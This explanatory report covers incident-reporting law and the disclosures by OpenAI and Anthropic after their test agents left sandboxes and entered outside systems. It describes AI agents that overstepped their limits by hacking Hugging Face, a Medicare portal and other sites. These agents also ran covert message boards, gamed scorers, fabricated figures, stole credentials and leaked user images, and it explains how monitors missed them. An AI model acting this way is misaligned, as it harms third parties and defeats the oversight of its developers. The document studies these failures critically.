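Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its reporting requirements have not yet taken effect. Covered companies would have to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA estimated that its 2024 proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The agency sent its final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027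 as the expected effective date.

AWS's outage would probably fall outside the act's reporting requirement. By the definition quoted in the National Law Review, an incident must jeopardise a system or its information "without lawful authority". The Enactors were AWS's own programs, malfunctioning while doing the job AWS had built them for. The limit makes sense for CISA, which collects reports mainly to warn other potential targets of an attacker's methods. A race condition in Amazon's private software does not threaten other companies' networks in that way. But the limit also means that a cloud provider need not report a bug that disables thousands of companies, even though a company must report a hacker who disables one of its systems. Even for attacks, the act keeps individual reports confidential and has CISA publish only anonymous summaries.

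A rule that US bank regulators adopted in 2021 is broader. It covers any event that actually harms a system's availability, whatever the cause, and requires a bank's service provider to alert the bank as soon as possible if the provider expects a serious disruption to last four hours or more. A bank whose AWS services met the rule's definition should therefore have heard from AWS that night, but the rule did not require AWS to tell the public.

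The SEC's 2023 rule requires a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident in a public filing within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* still listed the duty as in effect in September 2026. The SEC explained when adopting the rule that an accident can qualify even without malicious activity, although the rule's phrase "unauthorized occurrence" seems to exclude an internal bug. It is debatable whether a race condition counts as such an accident. Amazon probably did not have to file in any case, because its share price rose on the day of the outage, which suggests that the outage was not material.

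The rule also covers systems that a company uses but doesn't own, so a listed business that depended on AWS and lost a large part of a quarter's sales might have had to file, even though Amazon did not. Anthropic would come under the rule once its shares are listed. This is the only one of these rules that makes publication the default, but the test is what an outage costs the filing company's shareholders, and an outage that closes a customer's business for a day can be trivial to Amazon's investors.

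## OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The tests ran thousands of agents at once, each a copy of a model working on its own task. OpenAI had not asked any of them to attack another company.

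Amazon's customers noticed its October outage immediately. Hugging Face could tell that someone had broken in, but OpenAI held most of the evidence about who it was. The table lists the events in order, based mainly on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and unauthorised internet access | That team |
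| 27 June | OpenAI's responders trace an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue | OpenAI's security staff |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software service | Security staff; the next day, the software's maker |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out | Hugging Face, then law enforcement |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, source unknown | The public |
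| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | Neither company yet knows of the link |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate the test | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence and find that it matches | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI names its models as the source | The public |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff trace the episode back to May at a security conference | The public |
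| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | The public |

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the intrusion

The message board was a set of notes that agents left for one another in a shared software service, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. In its August report, OpenAI wrote one sentence about the internal team that noticed the board in late May, without naming the team or saying whether anyone on it told the security staff.

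The next sign did reach security staff, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network on 27 June. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, and found that agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Hacking tests tend to produce strange network traffic, and the responders had no report of harm to anyone outside, so their advice is easier to understand than it may now seem.

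The finding on 5 July is harder to excuse. The agents' traffic had knocked out the shared service, and responders repairing it found that agents had gained administrator control. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the public internet the next day.

OpenAI wrote that its incident detection and response leaders did not know at that point that the message board existed, or how significant it was, although its responders had identified the board eight days earlier. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's agents reportedly shared exploits with each other through a messaging board*, instead reported that OpenAI found the board and shut it on 4 July. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI removed the board without recognising it, since replacing the service would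 have erased the messages anyway. Under a law whose deadline runs from discovery, it matters a good deal whether the on-call engineer's knowledge counts as the company's.

OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also estimated that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Before July, it had used such monitoring mainly for its employees' use of coding agents, not for research tests.

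### When OpenAI made the connection and told Hugging Face

OpenAI says it found evidence on 20 July that its models were involved in the intrusion and told Hugging Face the same day. The alert on 19 July came from OpenAI's own network monitoring, and staff did not at first connect it with the intrusion, which Hugging Face had announced three days earlier. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. When OpenAI asked about the credentials, Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them because the intruder had taken them. Hugging Face added that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

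OpenAI did not make clear when Hugging Face found that name. If Hugging Face found it before 17 July, the two companies could have solved the case that day, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask about its own data. But Hugging Face may have found the name later, or not recognised it. On 16 July it wrote that it did not know which model had powered the attack, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one.

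Press accounts of the delay differ mostly because they start counting on different days. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* counted five days from Hugging Face's announcement to OpenAI's. The Decoder wrote that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation, by which time Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. Jackson and Ford's (2026) Transformer article, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, likewise gave about a week from the hack on 11 July. That interval was nine days by OpenAI's dates. The delay was one day if counted from the alert, and eight weeks if counted from when the team saw the message board in May.

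Nine days is the fairest measure of how long OpenAI did not know that its models were attacking, or had attacked, another company. The one-day figure measures how quickly OpenAI acted once it looked in the right place, and OpenAI did well on that.

Accounts also differ on who contacted whom first. Olson wrote in *OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face*, a Bloomberg column from the week of the announcement, that Hugging Face noticed the breach and contacted OpenAI. OpenAI later wrote that it made the first approach both times. It had left this unclear in its July notice, which referred only to the moment "when our teams connected". OpenAI's later version is more detailed and probably right, though it makes the company look better. Neither version changes the date, and NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* also puts Hugging Face's discovery in the week of 20 July.

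An earlier answer would have helped Hugging Face, which had to use its own logs of more than 17,000 actions to work out what the intruder had taken. It analyzed them with a downloadable Chinese model because the commercial models it first tried refused to process the attack data. Meanwhile, OpenAI held the agents' record of the attack, including credentials they had collected. Knowing that the intruder was a runaway test would also have mattered to Hugging Face, because a criminal would have been more likely to sell or use whatever the agents took.

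### What the first notice left out

In its 21 July notice, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models had carried out the intrusion, named one of them, and described in general terms how they got out and what they were looking for. It called the findings preliminary. The table compares the notice with two reports published five weeks later, one by OpenAI and one by outside investigators.

| | Notice of 21 July | Reports of 26 August |
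|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model" | GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5% of the agents) and an internal research prototype (about 95%) |
| Number of agents | Not given | About 1,200 on the message board, some 700 of them in the attack |
| Earlier warning signs | Not mentioned | Late May, 27 June and 5 July |
| Contribution of training | Not mentioned | Training had rewarded cheating and unauthorised messages between agents |
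| Discovery | By OpenAI's security team, with no date | 19 and 20 July, with Hugging Face's help |

OpenAI could not have known all of this on 21 July. The count of agents took weeks of work on the transcripts, and OpenAI found the effects of training by searching the records of millions of past runs. But it already knew that many agents had been working together. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders had disabled 311 file stores that agents used for messages. The next day's notice described what "the models" had done but did not mention that they were communicating. Other companies' security staff needed to know this because hundreds of cooperating agents can try many routes into a network at once. In August, OpenAI called the episode the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization".

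The security team also knew about an earlier takeover of the same software, which it had dealt with on 5 July. OpenAI's notice mentioned only the flaw that the agents had used to reach the internet, so a reader would have thought the escape was the first failure, when it was the second in a week. OpenAI might have been unsure on 21 July how the two events were related, but it could have disclosed both and said it was unsure.

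The notice also did not make clear whether the main model was still running. OpenAI did not stop all training and use of the model until 25 July, four days later. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

Hugging Face's first notice, published three days after it shut the agents out, was also incomplete. The company reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, and said it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. OpenAI reported in August that the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face did, however, tell its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

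### How the fuller account came out

OpenAI came under pressure to disclose more almost immediately. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were calling for more detail, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions at a media event on 23 July because the company was still investigating. The next day OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date for it. By 28 July Hugging Face had published a 23-page reconstruction. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted it with the seven bullet points that OpenAI added to its notice that day.

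One bullet point redescribed the "pre-release model", the more capable of the two, as an internal research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. OpenAI also said that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved "in exploiting Hugging Face". This appears to be true, but the wording is narrow. The August report disclosed that on 19 July agents running another unreleased model had regained administrator access to the shared service inside OpenAI's own network. That model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, though OpenAI stressed that the final stage of training differed between the two.

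The early signs first became public on 5 August, when two OpenAI employees, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, told the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas that agents had begun leaving each other messages in May (Eastland, *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face*, Bloomberg). Some of those agents had tasks they could not finish, in one case because staff had forgotten to upload a required file. The August report added the 27 June alert and the decision to let the test continue.

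The part on training is the most important addition, because it concerns how OpenAI makes its models and not just how it tests them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. OpenAI found that some of its training had rewarded the wrong things:

- An agent told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original got hold of the original, copied it and received full credit. Cheating of various kinds became more common over the training runs that produced the main model.
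- Agents whose tools did not work learned to search their surroundings for other ways to finish. OpenAI found that this also increased during one of those runs.
- OpenAI had trained models to cooperate through an official tool, and some began to cooperate without it. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly flat during the run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

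OpenAI had also trained the main model to be unusually persistent, and then gave it tasks that may have had no solution. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July ran a model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the earlier board and the unauthorised internet access were both available. If the team that noticed them in May had got them shut down, the model would have had less opportunity to learn from them. That might not have prevented the July attack, because the habit of improvising channels had other sources too.

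OpenAI described the attack as an outlier resulting from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". But several researchers told the outside investigators that the models involved had shown a general tendency to set up improvised message boards since at least May.

The August report does not explain why the staff who saw the signs did not pass them on, or why OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI wrote that it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's findings, but OpenAI's lawyers had hired the firm to assist them, an arrangement companies often use because it can keep an expert's work out of later lawsuits. The August report therefore gives OpenAI's conclusions, not CrowdStrike's.

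### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in two-day visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

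OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the models' private reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and the likely author of six more. This is good evidence that OpenAI had not withheld the transcripts of a large group of agents from that week.

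OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry in advance. The investigators had seven questions to answer, about matters such as which models took part, what the agents did and how they reasoned. Several others were out of scope:

- events before 26 June or after 13 July;
- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the security breach extended;
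- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and of its planned repairs.

They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. The restrictions affect the dated record above most. The team's observation in late May came a month before the permitted period. The 27 June alert and the 5 July discovery fell within it, but how staff handled them did not. Apart from a few points that Hugging Face or JFrog could confirm, OpenAI is the only source for what its people knew and when.

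The investigators also had no access to the main model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the model would do something worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, except the description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report, and cut some details of how it had trained the main model. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some judgment calls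 in the drafting and editing, but they stood by their findings.

Time was also short. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to do most of the reading. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Jackson and Ford. The investigators found errors in the model's work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

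The team also had only about 285 transcripts on its first two visits, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team received the much larger set only on the last visit, and Greenblatt wrote that it greatly changed their understanding of what the agents had been trying to do. For example, a word that kept appearing in the messages had seemed to refer to a phase in a joint project, but it was the name of an agent.

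Wijk and colleagues also disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' aims. OpenAI wrote in July that the models broke in to get the test's solutions, and in August it still described them as searching for answers. The investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. The investigators' account seems better supported because it is based on the agents' reasoning at the time, although a model selected much of the evidence they read.

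Jackson and Ford credited OpenAI with inviting outsiders at all but called the limits "terrifying". They mainly objected that the company that built the model chose the investigators and decided what they could see. Much of this criticism is fair, though OpenAI did twice invite the investigators back to fill gaps they had pointed out, and gave them more data each time. Wijk and colleagues praised its openness and called the exercise an "excellent precedent". But under this precedent, a company can allow close study of its models while keeping its managers' decisions out of view. Cotra herself wrote afterwards that the world should not have to rely on companies volunteering for this.

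### Whether OpenAI would have spoken without Hugging Face's notice

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the bluntest version of the charge against OpenAI. It says the company discloses only when third parties force it to, and that the public might never have heard of the intrusion if Hugging Face had stayed quiet.

The charge is correct about the order of events, since Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI did. But OpenAI's own monitoring raised the 19 July alert, and its staff then found the Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files. They would presumably have contacted Hugging Face about those credentials even without its announcement, but it is much less certain that OpenAI would then have told the public.

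OpenAI's conduct two weeks earlier counts against it here. On 5 July it learned that its agents had taken over an internal service. No outsider was pressing it to speak, and it told only JFrog, the software's maker. Reporting a flaw privately in this way is normal and responsible, and few companies would publish a problem that seemed to have stayed inside their own network. But a public account of this near miss would have shown others that test agents could do such things, and given Hugging Face some warning before the attack on 11 July.

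OpenAI also deserves only limited credit for disclosing its role on 21 July. Hugging Face already had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long. Still, it told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and the public a day later, before completing its investigation. It told neither the public nor the FBI about the 2023 theft from its staff forum, though no outside company was the victim of that theft.

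The August disclosures are better evidence of good faith. OpenAI revealed that a team had seen the message board in May and that on-call staff had let the test run on 27 June. No outsider had known either fact, and both were embarrassing and could help anyone suing the company. No law clearly required OpenAI to publish them, though it is disputed whether California's law required a report to the state. AWS's account of its October outage explained the software fault just as fully but admitted no comparable lapse of judgment by its staff.

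Hugging Face has not complained publicly about the timing. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told reporters that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record, and thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in a statement included in OpenAI's July notice. By then the two companies were working together on the investigation, and OpenAI had given Hugging Face special access to its models to help Hugging Face defend its systems, so Delangue had reasons to avoid criticizing OpenAI.

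In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had used two hijacked accounts to probe Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. The Straits Times article *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reported that this seemed to go beyond what OpenAI had described in August, but OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event.

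## Late and incomplete notices to outside organisations from OpenAI and Anthropic

Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days. Services Australia, the agency that delivers Australia's public health insurance, Medicare, didn't learn that an OpenAI agent had got into one of its websites until OpenAI emailed it almost twelve weeks later. By then OpenAI had known for at least four weeks. In July, Anthropic found break-ins by its own models and within days told the organisations it could reach, but it had overlooked a break-in from January.

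### The Medicare statistics portal

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures such as billing rates and the cost of medicines and is separate from the systems that hold patients' claims. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model, without the full safeguards of its public products, on research questions that it was supposed to answer from published statistics. One question was how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reprints much of OpenAI's statement.

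The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. It found that the portal's server would run commands sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read internal files and wrote some of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

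Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 (Australian Eastern time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
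| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises |

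Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands* gives the delay as 84 days, counted from the break-in rather than from when OpenAI discovered it. This figure seems to mix US and Australian dates. Albanese dated the break-in to 18 June, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. That was the US date, while the email's date of 10 September is Australian. The gap is 83 days if both dates are from the same country's calendar. OpenAI apparently did not know about the break-in for the first 54 days, and it knew but had not told the agency for the other 29.

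OpenAI attributed those 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm wastes an agency's time. But OpenAI needed only a few facts to warn the agency, and the flaw stayed open to anyone else who found it. The agency took the portal offline 34 days after OpenAI recorded the incident, and for 29 of those days OpenAI had not told the agency about it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, but the incident did not come up, according to Guardian Australia reporting cited in Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. It is not public whether Altman knew about the incident then.

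### What OpenAI's email got wrong

OpenAI sent its email to a public address for reporting security flaws, which staff checked once a day. OpenAI wrote that it was "notifying you of a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity" and recommended that the agency investigate, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. OpenAI disclosed that its own model had used the flaw and created a test file on the server, but the message resembled an independent researcher's bug report, and a busy reader might easily have taken it for one.

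The email was also wrong about credentials, meaning passwords or keys that open other systems. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to them. Less than three weeks later, its apology listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned this in between, but the government had relied on the email. A briefing on 18 September for the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, repeated that there was no evidence of access to credentials and described the incident as "low impact".

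OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), admitted that the company should have handled its response better. It also added three agencies to the list:

- At the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, a model obtained configuration details and logs through a public mapping tool.
- At Victoria's health department, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey totals. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this the department meant to be accessible.
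- At the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to get past access controls and failed, and what they downloaded appears to have been public.

OpenAI later added a fifth agency, the New South Wales parks service, where a model researching wildfires had used specially written queries to work out how a database was organised. The four cases besides Medicare seem much less serious, but an agency cannot know that its case is minor until somebody tells it what happened.

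### How the Australian government responded

The government caused some of the delay. The agency's staff took nearly a day and a half to find the email and began to validate the flaw only after the weekend. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of the incident for nine days. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard only after an aide to Gallagher asked whether anyone had told it, adding that "we will get asked when they were advised".

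The government also did not rush to tell the public. On 18 September an aide noticed press reports that OpenAI had begun publishing incidents and worried that it might publish this one next. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, replied that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without the agency's consent. The agency had a fair security reason for this, because staff were still searching the logs and had just formed a team to fix the portal's code. But the portal had been offline for three days, so that reason was weaker than it would have been a week earlier.

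Albanese announced the breach after speaking to Altman. He said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it had notified the agency "unacceptable". The government set up a taskforce to investigate the break-in, review AI-related cyber incidents and consider whether anyone had committed a crime. Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, but the taskforce will examine whether that law is suited to an intrusion that no person intended. The incident has strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law, which it plans for 2027.

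OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company should have informed the affected agencies much earlier. When a member asked whether staff had used AI to write the email, Kwon said he did not think so but would check. Guardian Australia then reported that the legal and security teams had used AI for parts of it, and that people had checked the final text. OpenAI has promised the agencies technical help. It has also promised its own Australian task force, which will include independent experts, to recommend how developers and governments should handle such cases (Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026)).

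### The wiki that OpenAI chose not to mention

OpenAI had already faced criticism that month for telling the public nothing about an incident. On 4 September a group of researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents used the wiki as a message board to share answers to a web research task and ways around their test environment's restrictions. Reuters found that they had also taken over "a host of other sites", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

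OpenAI officials knew about the wiki and decided not to disclose it, according to *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, a Reuters report published by CNA. OpenAI said it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. The first reason is defensible, since anyone can usually edit a wiki and the agents may not have broken into anything. The second is weaker, because OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face intrusion described agents leaving messages in a shared service on its own network, whereas here they were filling up someone else's website. The owner of a small dormant site is also unlikely to notice, so the public heard of it only because outsiders went looking. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages, only after others had reported it.

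On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six cases in which a model behaved in ways it should not have. Employees can flag possible cases, which the safety and alignment teams then investigate. The Australian aide's email quoted press reports that OpenAI would publish cases "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. These are definite deadlines, but OpenAI apparently decides when a case is ready.

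OpenAI published the six reports almost four months after it discovered several of the cases on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. In one, a model found someone's exposed access key and used it without permission to look up earnings in a California county. When it still could not get the figures, it made some up. OpenAI called the six an initial set, not a full account. The set did not include the Medicare case, although OpenAI had recorded it in August and emailed the agency six days before publication.

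### The 53 images and the US government websites

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. The links were not publicly listed, and OpenAI said the hosts had removed most of the images. It had tightened the security of its research systems in August, after the agents posted the images, but would not say when this happened or whether the images showed real people.

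The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents posted ChatGPT user images online in error*, an AFP story, describes the images as coming from users who had authorised OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. But Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* that OpenAI uses consumers' data for training unless they opt out, so some of these users may never have made a choice.

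OpenAI had also run the images through a privacy filter, and says it can no longer link them to the people who uploaded them. If so, the filter protected users while the images stayed inside the company, but presumably also prevents OpenAI from telling them that their pictures leaked. In that situation a public statement is the only notice users will receive, so it should include the dates and the kinds of picture involved.

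OpenAI confirmed on the same day that its models had accessed the websites of the SEC and the US Census Bureau. It said they had retrieved only public information and that it had found no sign of unauthorised access. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that the agents had used public access keys to read Census data and had reposted data from the SEC. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, separately reported that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education civil rights website. An agency may never know about a failed attempt, so a near miss like this one can easily go unreported.

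By then OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations of improper activity and expected its review to take months. Reuters counted more than 15 incidents that OpenAI, outside researchers or Albanese had made public since July.

### Anthropic's first three incidents

On Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI named its models as the source of the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began reviewing its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. By Friday Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations, and on Monday it notified the organisations.

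In all three tests, Claude was trying to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. It was told it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. In one test, the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the credentials it stole there to go further into the company's systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

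Anthropic notified affected organisations much faster than OpenAI notified Services Australia. The two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. It published its account on 30 July, before it had managed to reach the third. Publishing then seems justified, because Anthropic named none of the three and wanted other developers to check their own tests. But it did not make clear in July whether it had contacted the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the package. It had notified the PyPI team, which was a sensible first step, but that notice may not reach those owners.

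The July account was incomplete in other ways. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. A longer analysis on 9 September added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic also withdrew its claim that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures. It now thought Claude had been too ready to dismiss evidence that its targets were real, and that the July post had relied too much on Claude's own stated beliefs. Anthropic blamed its wish to publish quickly. This is a real drawback of early disclosure, though Anthropic corrected itself within six weeks and published the full transcript of the PyPI case.

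### Why the scan missed the January incident

Anthropic's September post also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the test, but a faulty setup prevented it from stopping. After trying to give up seven more times, it found a way onto the internet and accessed a third party's machine. It used a password from a file there to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information. It stopped only when it had used up its allowance of text, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

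The July review missed this, although the evidence had been in Anthropic's storage since January. To save time, Anthropic had listed the runs that might have had internet access using an "agentic search", in which an AI agent looks through the records, and the search overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed them in August while assembling records for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that was going to investigate the incidents.

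Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents but nothing else as serious. This is good evidence that no similar break-in remains in those records, although Anthropic relied on its own model to judge them. METR's agreement also lets it look beyond the dates of the incidents, which OpenAI did not allow its investigators to do.

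The table separates the time each developer took to find a break-in from the time it took to tell the organisation.

| Case | Break-in | Time to find it | Time from finding it to telling the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | About 54 days | About 29 days |
| Anthropic, first three | April at the earliest | Up to nearly four months | 3 days for two organisations, longer for the third |
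| Anthropic, fourth | January | Six to eight months | Not public, but complete by 9 September |

A reporting deadline that runs from discovery limits only the delay in the last column. If the law had required both companies to notify affected organisations within 72 hours, OpenAI would have had to email Services Australia by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Anthropic would have met the deadline for the two organisations it could reach. But the rule would not have shortened the months in which the fourth organisation did not know that someone had its passwords, and a developer that never searched its records would never have broken it.

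If the deadline instead ran from the break-in, it would have passed for the January incident long before Anthropic began its review, and every old case the review found would have been evidence that Anthropic had broken the law. That would discourage the kind of search that found these incidents. Better monitoring avoids the dilemma by shortening the time between a break-in and its discovery. When an OpenAI model got around network filters on 20 September, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, but OpenAI knew about the incident that day.

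In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, Anthropic reported some less serious cases in which Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to. Their request deserves respect while the flaws remain open, but without the names, outsiders have only Anthropic's word that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

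### When the tester informs the developer

A developer can also learn about an incident from someone else. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test attempts and informed the developer. In its September analysis, Anthropic mentions an incident that the institute had reported from its testing of Claude Mythos 5, and promises to study those transcripts too.

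An outside tester has less reason than a developer to ignore bad results, and its report makes it hard to dispute when the developer learned of a problem. But the institute can report only on models it can test. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Financial Times revealed in September that Anthropic had withheld its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the institute.

### The tens of thousands of episodes

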